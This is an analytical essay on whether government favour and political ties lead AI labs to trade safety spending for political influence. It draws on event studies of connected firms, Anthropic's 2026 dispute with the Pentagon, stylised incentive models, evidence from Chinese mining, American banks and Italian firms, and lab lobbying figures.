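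Some studies better separate the value of political ties from the effects of policy. Schabus's *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* examines firms whose network ties to Donald Trump predate his 2016 campaign, when few firms could have sought him out for political reasons. These firms had significantly higher abnormal returns around his election, and firms that later became disconnected from his administration lost value. The losses are more persuasive evidence that the ties themselves add value, because losing a tie changes one firm's access while national policy stays roughly the same.

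Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that firms had positive abnormal returns when their executives met key policymakers. After Trump's victory in 2016, firms with access to the Obama administration had significantly lower returns. A firm may get a meeting because it already has good prospects, so the returns around the meetings are weaker evidence that access adds value than the drop after the election.

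Civil servants carry out most safety reviews, so ties to officials may matter more to an AI lab than ties to politicians. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, studied the share prices of Japanese companies that hired high-ranking former officials. Investors responded positively when the hires were senior people from the economic ministries. Interviewees told Incerti that former officials brought valuable connections but often lacked technical or managerial expertise. If investors shared that view, they valued these hires mainly for their access to government.

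### Geithner, Cheney and the importance of discretion

The largest American estimate comes from the financial crisis. On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, would become Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues identified financial firms with ties to Geithner from his appointment diary and shared seats on the boards of charities and business groups. Connected firms gained about 6% relative to other financial firms by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12% after ten trading days. They lost value in January 2009, when questions about Geithner's taxes threatened his confirmation.

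The government also rescued Citigroup, the firm with the most ties to Geithner, during the weekend between the leak and the official announcement. To keep the rescue from distorting the results, Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the 10% of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's. That left 15 firms connected through the diary and 9 through the boards. They also adjusted for shared noise, based on how the firms' shares had moved together over an earlier 250 trading days. Most of the results held, but the two-day effect lost statistical significance in a test that limits the influence of extreme cases, so a few firms may account for much of that effect.

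*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) reanalysed the case with synthetic controls, which compare each connected firm after the news with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had previously moved in the same way. Simple comparisons gave gaps of 1.9% to 3.0%. One version of the method reduced these to between 0.1% and 0.3%, none of them statistically significant. The paper calls its figures cumulative, but the simple gaps match the average daily gaps in Acemoglu and colleagues' published data. If the adjusted figures are also daily averages, they add up to roughly 1% to 3% over the eleven days. That is far less than 12% and could be due to chance, but it would still be a lot of money for a large bank.

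Acemoglu and colleagues also used a synthetic comparison group and still found an effect, so the answer seems to depend on how the researcher builds the comparison. *Bayesian Propensity Score-Augmented Latent Factor Models for Causal Inference* (2026) takes up the case again and describes the underlying problem, which is that firms likely to know Geithner may also have been exposed to economic or political forces that the data do not measure. This concern is serious because the survival of several banks was in doubt that week, and it makes the 12% figure look too high.

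Ties to Vice-President Dick Cheney, by contrast, seem to have been worth nothing. Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, identified connected companies through corporate board links and looked at four kinds of news:

- Cheney's heart attacks;
- his appointment to lead the search for a vice-presidential candidate, and his surprise selection of himself;
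- changes in the odds of a Bush victory in 2000;
- changes in the odds of war in Iraq.

In every case they found that the value of a tie was "precisely estimated as zero". A precise estimate of zero leaves little room for a large effect, so this is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. They concluded that American institutions were keeping personal favours under control.

The same institutions were in place in 2008, so they cannot explain why Geithner's ties might have been valuable when Cheney's were not. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to discretion in a crisis. The Treasury was then distributing a $700 billion rescue fund under criteria that few outsiders understood, and its decision could determine whether a particular bank survived. Even an honest secretary might take calls from people he knew and hire some of them. Firms connected to three other Treasury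 secretaries, who were nominated in calmer times, did not gain from the nominations. When President Bush nominated Henry Paulson, the head of Goldman Sachs, in 2006, Goldman's shares fell by more than the market. Suharto always had this kind of discretion. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite earlier research from Malaysia, which found that ties to Prime Minister Mahathir accounted for around 20% of firms' market value during a crisis in the late 1990s.

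This explanation is plausible, but it rests on few cases. With five Treasury nominations to test, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level by luck alone is about 23%, although the strongest Geithner results also passed a 1% test. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that few studies of ties to the American executive branch have been published because earlier attempts found nothing significant. If so, published studies overstate the value of an ordinary tie.

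The government's power over frontier AI labs in mid-2026 looked more like the Treasury's power in 2008 than like that of Cheney's office. Officials had wide discretion, the criteria for reviewing models were secret, and a single letter had led a lab to withdraw its main products within hours. Judging by the earlier studies, investors should have cared a good deal about how the government treated each lab. The situation differed from 2008 in that no leading lab was known to be close to failure and Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court.

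### What investors did when Washington acted against Anthropic

This expectation is hard to test because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares when the government acted. Anthropic was still preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in mid-November, when The Next Web published *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Google's AI division and xAI belong to listed companies, but those companies' share prices also depend on advertising, rockets and other businesses.

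The most direct price evidence comes from the June export controls. A contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid that tracks Anthropic's expected share price fell about 3.7%, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*. At the valuation of nearly $965 billion reported at the time for the planned IPO, a fall of that size would be worth about $36 billion. But few people trade the contract, and the figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market. We would also need to know how much the contract moves on an ordinary day to tell whether 3.7% was unusual.

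Even if the fall was a real response, investors may have seen either little danger or a severe danger that they expected to pass. If they believed that permanent controls would destroy a third of Anthropic's value, but that the controls had only a one-in-nine chance of becoming permanent, they would have marked the company down by 3.7%. This second explanation is at least as plausible as the first, because Anthropic was already negotiating with the government and the controls ended within three weeks.

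Another approach is to look at the shares of listed companies that own part of a lab, but these respond only weakly to changes in the lab's value. Suppose a lab worth $900 billion loses 10% of its value, and a company worth $2.5 trillion owns 15% of the lab. The company's part of the $90 billion loss is $13.5 billion, so its shares should fall by about 0.5%, a third of the daily noise of 1.5% in the earlier example. For the shares to fall by twice their daily noise, the lab would have to lose $500 billion, more than half its value. Some large shareholders also build competing models or sell computing power to the lab's rivals, so bad news for the lab may be partly good news for them. The Miami Herald article reports that AI shares in general barely reacted to the controls, but the controls could still have harmed Anthropic.

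Rivals' shares are no easier to interpret. The Chinese developer Zhipu rose 33% on the Monday after the controls began, but it had also unveiled its most advanced open model within hours of Anthropic's withdrawal. Government action against one lab can also raise rivals' shares, because they may win its customers, or lower them, because investors may fear that they will be next. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that in March, technology groups representing companies such as Google and Apple asked Trump to reconsider the Pentagon's label because they expected it to harm the rest of the industry. If they were right, the label affected other AI companies too, which makes them a poor baseline for Anthropic.

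There is even less evidence about favour than about disfavour. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose almost 20% on the news that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research (The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Cashed In One Day After Handing Tech Firm CoreWeave*). This suggests that investors may value government approval highly, but it is a single case, and the figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market. The rise may also reflect the ordinary commercial value of joining the programme.

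### Anthropic's claimed losses and its rising valuation

In its lawsuits over the Pentagon's label, Anthropic described the cost in terms of contracts. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, an automated news summary, lists the losses that executives reported:

- One customer paused a deal worth $15 million.
- Two financial firms refused to close deals worth $80 million in total unless they could cancel at will.
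- Another client cut a $10 million deal by half.
- Expected annual revenue from the public sector fell from more than $500 million to about $350 million.

Anthropic's larger estimate, of billions in lost sales, depended on military contractors cutting ties on a wide scale. The company also said the label was endangering its fundraising. It had good reason to present the damage as serious, because it was asking the court for urgent relief.

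Anthropic's valuation still rose sharply. The company announced a funding round at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February, less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, and its reported IPO valuation in June was about two and a half times as high. The June figure comes from press reports, not a completed sale, but the increase is too large to fit the simple view that losing the government's favour ruins a lab.

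Despite the rise, the dispute may have lowered Anthropic's value, since rapid growth in its commercial business could have hidden a loss of tens of billions of dollars. A rough calculation helps explain why investors stayed calm about the label. If they valued the company at, say, 30 times its annual revenue, losing $150 million a year from the public sector would reduce its value by $4.5 billion, or less than 0.5% of $965 billion. The export controls were potentially much worse because they affected sales to everyone. Owners therefore probably have more to fear from an agency that can keep a model off the market than from an angry customer, even one as large as the Pentagon.

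Even a small percentage gain can create a strong incentive at these valuations. If government favour added 1% to the value of a lab worth $965 billion, its owners would gain almost $10 billion, far more than the lab would need to spend on lobbyists and donations. Milyo's objection applies here as well, because if political spending reliably bought such favour, companies should spend much more on it than they do. The studies of connected firms also measure ties, donations and access, which are closer to political alignment than to procedural cooperation. None estimates what a firm gains by giving technical reviewers its product early and answering their questions.

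## How a lab divides its effort between safety and politics

Whether a lab's owners pursue government favour at the expense of safety depends on which conduct the government rewards. The small model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### A model of one lab's choice

A lab spends s on safety and p on political alignment. It chooses both amounts to maximise

V[(1 − w)q√s + w√p] + b√s − s − p

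The part beginning with V is the reward from reviewers. V is the value of a favourable review, w is the weight (from 0 to 1) that reviewers give to loyalty, and q is how well they detect safety, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The term b√s is the lab's own benefit from avoiding accidents, which doesn't depend on the review. The last two terms are costs. The square roots give spending diminishing returns, so a lab must spend four times as much to get twice the effect.

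One more unit of safety spending brings the lab ((1 − w)qV + b)/(2√s) and costs 1. The lab keeps spending until the two are equal, which gives

s = (((1 − w)qV + b)/2)²

One more unit of political spending brings wV/(2√p), so by the same reasoning

p = (wV/2)²

The table starts from V = 20, w = 0.2, q = 0.5 and b = 4, and changes only what each row mentions.

| Setting | Safety spending | Political spending |
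|---|---|---|
| No reward (V = 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Starting values | 36 | 4 |
| Loyalty counts for more (w = 0.6) | 16 | 36 |
| Reward doubles (V = 40) | 100 | 16 |
| Detection doubles (q = 1) | 100 | 4 |
| Reward doubles, total budget of 40 | 34.5 | 5.5 |
| Loyalty dominates (w = 0.9), total budget of 40 | 2.9 | 37.1 |

When w rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the lab cuts safety spending by more than half and spends nine times as much on politics. Even then, it spends four times as much on safety as it would with no reward. Critics who compare this scheme with a better-designed reward and defenders who compare it with no reward could therefore both be right.

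Doubling the reward raises spending on both safety and politics. Doubling detection raises safety spending by the same amount but leaves political spending at 4, so a government that wants more safety would do better to improve its tests than to offer a larger reward.

So far the lab can find money for anything that pays. Suppose instead that it has a fixed budget of 40 for safety and politics together. It then divides the budget so that

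√s/√p = ((1 − w)qV + b)/(wV)

At the starting values this ratio is 3, so the lab spends nine times as much on safety as on politics, or 36 against 4. Doubling V lowers the ratio to 2.5 and safety spending to about 34.5, because the reward grows while the lab's own benefit from avoiding accidents stays the same. The effect is small, and safety spending would not fall below 32 however large V became. A heavy weight on loyalty reduces safety spending far more. At w = 0.9 the lab spends about 2.9 on safety, less than it would with no reward.

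Whether rewarding loyalty diverts a lab's effort from safety to politics depends on how much loyalty counts (w), how well reviewers detect safety (q), and whether safety and politics draw on the same scarce resources. For the real review of frontier models, w and q are unknown because the framework is secret.

### Rewarding what is easy to see

The idea that a reward can draw effort away from unmeasured work comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers may neglect the latter. They derived the best rate of pay, α, for measured results:

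α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of doing more of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the test scores. If the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller, possibly zero. If they don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the school can reward test results without harming other teaching. The lab model without a budget is like the second case, which is why a larger reward raised both kinds of spending.

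Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who hires a building contractor. If careful work is essential but can't be measured, while finishing on time can, the homeowner should offer a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to the deadline. This extreme result holds only if the two tasks compete completely for the contractor's attention and the contractor will do some careful work without extra pay.

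Political alignment is a simpler case than punctuality because the public gains nothing from it, so it should earn no reward. Procedural cooperation is closer to the teaching example because it is both useful and easy to observe. If the engineers who prepare models for reviewers would otherwise be doing safety research, a generous reward for prompt and complete submissions could reduce that research even when political loyalty earns no reward. This is a reason to keep rewards for procedural cooperation modest until reviewers can measure safety better.

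*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell AI systems. In its model, a seller must meet a visible standard of openness to inspection and separately decides how much to do to prevent harm. Penalties require evidence, which the seller partly controls, so the seller does exactly what the visible standard requires and too little to prevent harm. In the paper's worked example, whose numbers are also invented, the socially best level of harm prevention is 0.60. A seller whose customers cannot easily switch to a rival, and who faces no independent audit, chooses 0.23. Making it easier to switch raises this to 0.33, and adding a strong independent audit raises it to 0.60. The audit would be enough to reach 0.60 even if customers remained locked in. Such an audit plays the same role as a higher q in the lab model.

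### Rivals who compete for favour

The lab model has only one lab, but a lab may spend more on politics when a rival might win the favour instead. Economists often model such rivalry as a contest of the kind Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose two labs compete for a contract worth 100. If one spends y, the other does best by spending √(100y) − y. If the first spends 1, the second should spend 9. The first should then spend 21, and the second should respond with almost 25. Spending settles at 25 each. Each lab then has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent 1, but its expected gain is 25 rather than 49. With n equal labs, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so five labs would spend 80 in total for the same contract.

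The contest model fits a contract that only one lab can win better than it fits clearance, since reviewers can clear several models. But a lab still gains customers if reviewers delay its rival. Rivalry need not lead to political spending. If reviewers awarded the prize for demonstrated safety, the same contest would push labs to spend more on safety.

*Additive Multi-Effort Contests* (Hausken, 2016) studies rivals who can compete in several ways at once. When their efforts add together, having more kinds of effort available leaves the competitors better off and wastes less of the prize, at least in the case with an exact solution. Earlier work had found the opposite for efforts that multiply one another. If reviewers add safety and loyalty together when they judge a lab, labs may therefore prefer a review that counts both. The public could still lose, because a lab that saves money by competing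 through politics may be spending less on safety.

### Formal models of AI safety

Putting more effort into safety may reduce risk less than it seems to, because a lab can respond by developing its models faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research into stronger models. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% leads the labs to raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the safety share at 25% and a common limit on research set to serve the labs' joint interest, the probability would be about 4%. The starting probability of 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

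Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by raising safety effort, but they don't remove each lab's reason to race. A government that rewards labs for safety spending could likewise reduce risk without removing that reason.

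Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, much as the lab with a budget of 40 divides money between safety and politics. In their model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. Extra money from a government contract would therefore not necessarily make a lab safer, even if the lab spent none of it on politics.

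Customers can also give labs a reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied a model provider that serves several competing businesses. The provider can charge more for a safer model because it saves those businesses the cost of accidents. But bargaining gives the provider only part of this saving, so it may invest too little. In terms of the lab model, b is positive but too low. Tsoy considers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes. Customers would probably pay much less for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

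Formal models give different results for weak safety rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment as long as the firms stay in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives examples in which a minimum standard leaves an AI model less safe than no regulation would. The developer of a general AI model can do less safety work because the company that adapts it must meet the standard anyway. This happens only when the minimum is below the level of safety that the companies would have reached without regulation. Tsoy attributes the different results to how the models treat safety costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which removes the problem that q represents.

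The reviewers' incentives help determine q. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that decide whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to be safe. In one example, good tests cost the regulator 1 and the government offers a payment of 1.2.

If the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator with good tests loses the 1 it spent, because companies behave safely and it catches nobody. It would do better to spend nothing. Under a second scheme, the government always pays the regulator unless it fails to catch an unsafe company. A regulator with good tests then deters unsafe conduct and keeps 0.2 after costs, while one with poor tests misses the unsafe companies and gets nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the second scheme.

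Their result depends on the government finding out what a regulator missed. The government may manage this for common failures, but it could discover a catastrophic one too late. The model also leaves out that the regulator wants to keep its customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may approve whatever they are shown. A lab that expects this has less reason to spend on safety, even if loyalty doesn't influence the review.

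### Where the simple model may mislead

Safety and politics may help or hinder each other. Officials who trust a lab might share intelligence about threats that its safety team can use. A good safety record might also make a lab's political case easier. Adding a term c√s√p to the lab's gain allows for this, with c positive if the two kinds of spending support each other and negative if they conflict. With no fixed budget, safety spending becomes

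s = ((2((1 − w)qV + b) + cwV)/(4 − c²))²

In the original model, raising w, the weight on loyalty, from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts safety spending from 36 to 16. With the same change in w, safety spending falls from about 48 to 34 when c = 0.5, and from about 34 to 7 when c = −0.5. If c is greater than 2q (but below 2, so that spending doesn't grow without limit), a greater weight on loyalty raises safety spending.

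Whether c is positive or negative probably depends on what officials ask for. A donation has little direct effect on a model's safety, but removing a safeguard to please an agency affects it directly. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms partly for this reason. Demands to remove safeguards could do more harm than a lobbying budget of any size, though meeting them may cost the lab almost nothing.

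The assumption of a fixed budget is also questionable, because safety researchers can't easily become lobbyists, and a lab that can raise billions of dollars can hire both. *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol, 1990) suggests how effort could still shift from safety to politics over a longer period. It argues that the rewards a society offers steer ambitious people toward either productive work or seeking privileges. In ancient Rome, men of rank could respectably make fortunes from land, moneylending and public office, but not from industry or commerce. Cicero governed a province honestly and still came home with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he considered a luxurious annual income. Baumol acknowledged that such historical cases are not conclusive.

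He also noted that when rewards change, some people may drop out and be replaced by others with different talents, rather than the same people changing jobs. A lab that depends on official favour might similarly promote executives who get on well with officials and lose researchers who dislike the compromises. Its safety budget could look healthy for some time while this happened. Senior executives' attention is scarcer than money even in the short run, since they can't spend the same hours negotiating with the White House and deciding whether a model is ready. The fixed budget of 40 therefore describes attention better than a large lab's finances.

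Finally, a lab may care about safety for its own sake. With b = 12 instead of 4, raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts safety spending from 100 to 64. The lab remains much safer than one that cares less, but it still responds to the reward. Self-interest can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms interested only in profit may both slow down if the risk of a disaster that would ruin them is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because each can build a lead before its rival responds.

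A smaller gap between private and public interests would make b a stronger protection, but each lab bears only part of the harm it could cause. Good motives may even increase political spending, because a lab that considers its rivals reckless might seek official favour to keep them from winning a contract or setting policy. The formula for p does not contain b, so it leaves out this effect.

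## Whether politically connected firms spend less on safety

Economists have measured how some politically connected firms behave in industries other than AI, where such firms have a much longer history. The most relevant studies concern worker deaths in China, risk-taking by American banks and innovation in Italy. In all of them, cause and effect are hard to separate. Connections may lead a firm to neglect safety, but a firm that is already weak or dangerous may also have the most to gain from connections.

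### Worker deaths in China

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, counted deaths at listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction between 2008 and 2013. They classed a company as connected if a top executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. Their data cover 1,332 deaths over 1,475 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year).

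Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. They were also larger and had more state ownership. After adjusting for these differences, and for industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang still found a gap of about 0.05. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is one extra death every two years.

Dangerous companies may hire former officials precisely because they are dangerous, and Fisman and Wang's own model allows for this. In the model, a connected executive lets the firm skip its safety spending, and the firm gains from the hire if

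s ≥ (R − C)α + pF

Here s is the safety spending that the firm avoids, R − C is its profit before safety costs, α is the share of that profit that the executive takes, p is the chance of a fatal accident, and F is the fine for one. Suppose the profit is 100, the executive takes 5%, and a fatal accident has a one-in-ten chance and a fine of 20. Hiring the executive is then worthwhile only if the firm avoids at least 7 in safety spending. A chemical plant whose safety rules are expensive to follow might therefore seek political connections when a firm with lower safety costs would not.

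To deal with this problem, Fisman and Wang compared each company's death rate in years when it had a connected executive with its rate in years when it did not. The rate was still more than twice as high in the connected years. This comparison accounts for any danger that stays the same over time, such as the depth of a mine. It can't rule out that a company hired a former official in the same year that it decided to expand a risky operation, because the executives were in post before the year's accidents but not necessarily before that decision.

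After similar adjustments, connected companies had a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher than other companies, so they do not appear to have been financially weaker.

Changes in officials' incentives provide further evidence that connections caused deaths. From 2005 onwards, some provinces made promotion for local officials, including safety regulators, depend on meeting a safety target. Death rates were lower under these policies, mainly at connected companies, as one would expect if officials had been shielding them. But provinces with more coal mining were more likely to adopt the policies, so adoption was not random, and Fisman and Wang call the result suggestive. They also found that connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the change, perhaps because the companies redirected their influence from safety rules to environmental ones.

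In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by about 8% relative to those of unconnected companies that had also had one. Connected companies were also more likely to lose their connected executives. But in 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connections in the year after a fatal accident, the executives moved to other senior jobs. Executives who expect to find another post have less reason than the owners to worry about safety.

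### Banks that looked safer but took more risk

Researchers have used the American bank rescue of 2008 and 2009 to study how government support affects risk-taking. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, examined 537 listed financial firms that were eligible for the Capital Purchase Program, which invested $205 billion in the industry. Among applicants in similar financial condition, those with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved. Firms that lobbied more or made larger campaign contributions were also approved more often.

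These firms seem to have benefited from current influence over the relevant officials, not simply from being better run or better informed. Duchin and Sosyura found that lobbying unrelated agencies had little effect, as did ties to regulators that had ended before the programme.

After the programme, the most connected quarter of recipients did worse than the least connected quarter. For example, their quarterly share returns fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the other group's. The two groups had performed about equally well beforehand, which counts against the idea that weak firms had built up the connections. Still, some banks may have used their contacts because they had problems that only insiders knew about.

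A companion paper, *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012), measured risk directly rather than returns. It compared banks that the government approved for aid with similar banks that the government turned down. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets, which regulators watch closely, rose by 13.6% relative to the others. Their risk of default nevertheless rose by 21.4%, because they moved into riskier mortgages, corporate loans and securities. Most of this shift took place within the same asset classes, so it did not show up in the regulatory ratios.

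The z-score, a common measure of how far a bank is from default, shows how both changes can happen at once:

z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / variability of returns

A bank with a return of 1%, a capital ratio of 10% and variability of 2% has a z-score of 5.5. If it raises its capital ratio to 11.4% but makes riskier loans that raise variability to 3%, its z-score falls to about 4.1. The bank is now closer to default, although a regulator who looks only at capital would think it safer.

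The Treasury may have approved banks that were heading for trouble anyway. To allow for this, Duchin and Sosyura used an instrumental variable, which changes a bank's chance of approval but should not affect its risk in any other way. Their instrument was whether a bank's location tied it to members of the finance committees in the House of Representatives. The method fails if well-connected banks took more risk because they expected protection whether or not they were approved. In that case, the estimated effect of aid would be unreliable, but political favour would still have encouraged risk.

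Banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risks by a similar amount, which suggests that the money itself was not the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura favor the explanation that banks and their investors took approval as a sign that the government would probably protect the banks again. Esade's *Risky business* describes later research, on data from 1980 to 2014, that also found bailouts encouraged risk-taking.

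The programme may still have served its purpose of increasing lending, even though favouritism distorted it. Li (2013) agrees that political ties helped banks to get aid, but found that the aid significantly increased lending. Duchin and Sosyura found no significant change in the volume of lending.

### Politicians and patents in Italy

In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018) combined Italian records on more than 4 million firms with patents, election results and a register of local politicians from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected in any year when it employed at least one local politician. On average, the largest firm in a regional industry had the most politicians and the fewest patents per 100 white-collar workers. This is only a correlation, and size alone might explain it, since larger American firms also innovate less for their size.

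Akcigit and colleagues got a better test of cause from close elections, because chance largely decides who wins them. They compared firms that employed a politician from the narrowly winning party with firms that employed one from the narrowly losing party. More than 2,000 municipal elections in the period had a margin of under two percentage points. The firms on the winning side then grew much more in size, but not in productivity. Weak firms seeking connections cannot explain this result, since both groups already employed politicians and chance largely decided which politicians gained power. However, the test did not cover patents, so it does not show that connections reduce innovation.

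Innovation is also a poor measure of safety at an AI lab, because a favoured lab that became complacent might develop dangerous capabilities more slowly than one racing to catch up.

The Italian study's findings on why firms seek connections are more useful here. Akcigit and colleagues measured how often newspaper articles about an industry mentioned words such as "regulation", "licence" and "red tape". An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a 44% increase in the share of connected firms. The share of an industry's output that the public sector bought made no significant difference. If AI labs behave similarly, a burdensome safety review could lead them to seek political connections even if the government offered no contracts.

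### What carries over to AI

In China, political connections were valuable because regulators could otherwise force a company to spend money on safety. The Commerce Department's testing unit cannot do this, so labs had little to gain from the unit's protection until June 2026, when export controls showed that officials could take a model off the market. The Chinese evidence will become more relevant if Congress makes safety review binding.

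Within weeks of a fatal accident, Chinese companies also faced consequences for neglecting safety, and such accidents were frequent enough for investors and officials to learn from them. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model might be the first of its kind, so there may be no earlier accidents to reveal that a favoured lab has become careless.

The bank studies are the closest parallel to AI safety review. Capital ratios measured one part of a bank's risk, and approved banks took more risk in ways the ratios did not measure. Safety reviewers test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A lab that felt protected could do well on these tests while taking more risk elsewhere, for example in how it used unreleased models inside the company.

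It is less clear that any lab feels protected. The government has not rescued a lab the way it rescued the banks, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a lab's standing with the government can change within days. A lab's owners might still expect leniency after an accident if they believed the military could not do without the lab's models.

The Chinese and bank results also depend on having many companies to compare. Six labs observed for three years would provide only 18 firm-years, about 1% of the number in Fisman and Wang's data. Even a doubling of accidents at favoured labs would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

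### What the labs spend on politics

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item based on a Financial Times report, gives figures for the first half of 2026. The last column of the table shows a grade for how well each company had kept its safety commitments to the White House by the end of 2024.

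| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Change | Grade on White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years | At least 60% |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years | At least 60% |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled | 83% |

Anthropic spent about $1.2 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025 and OpenAI a little over $1.1 million, if the changes are measured from that period. Both have kept raising their spending. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that together they spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about $2.6 million in the first quarter. Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter.

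Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

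Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

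A company may lobby because it is out of favour, or to support a law that the administration opposes, so this money should not all be treated as a sign of political alignment. Anthropic increased its lobbying the fastest of the four companies in the table during the same months that it was fighting the Pentagon. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a further jump in the third quarter to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. This fits the Italian evidence that firms seek political influence when they face more rules.

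Lobbying also costs too little to force a large lab to cut its safety work. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, Anthropic spent as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as seven researchers would cost over the same period. The $180 million in election money would pay for 180 researchers for a year, but some of it came from investors and executives who would not otherwise have spent it on a lab's safety team. Executives' time is scarcer than money, and lobbying reports do not measure it.

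### What is known about the labs' safety work

American labs must disclose what they spend on lobbying, but they do not have to report how many safety researchers they employ, how much computing power those researchers use or what the work costs. Even voluntary figures would be hard to compare, because one lab might count security staff or routine product testing as safety work while another did not. The best substitutes are independent gradings. These are percentages based on published documents, while lobbying reports are in dollars, so the two cannot be combined to show whether a lab has shifted effort from safety to lobbying.

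In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point only if its publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 54%.

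The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A company got zero if it published too little evidence, even if it had taken security measures, and companies have good reasons to keep some of those measures secret. Apple also had less time than the others because it signed only in July 2024.

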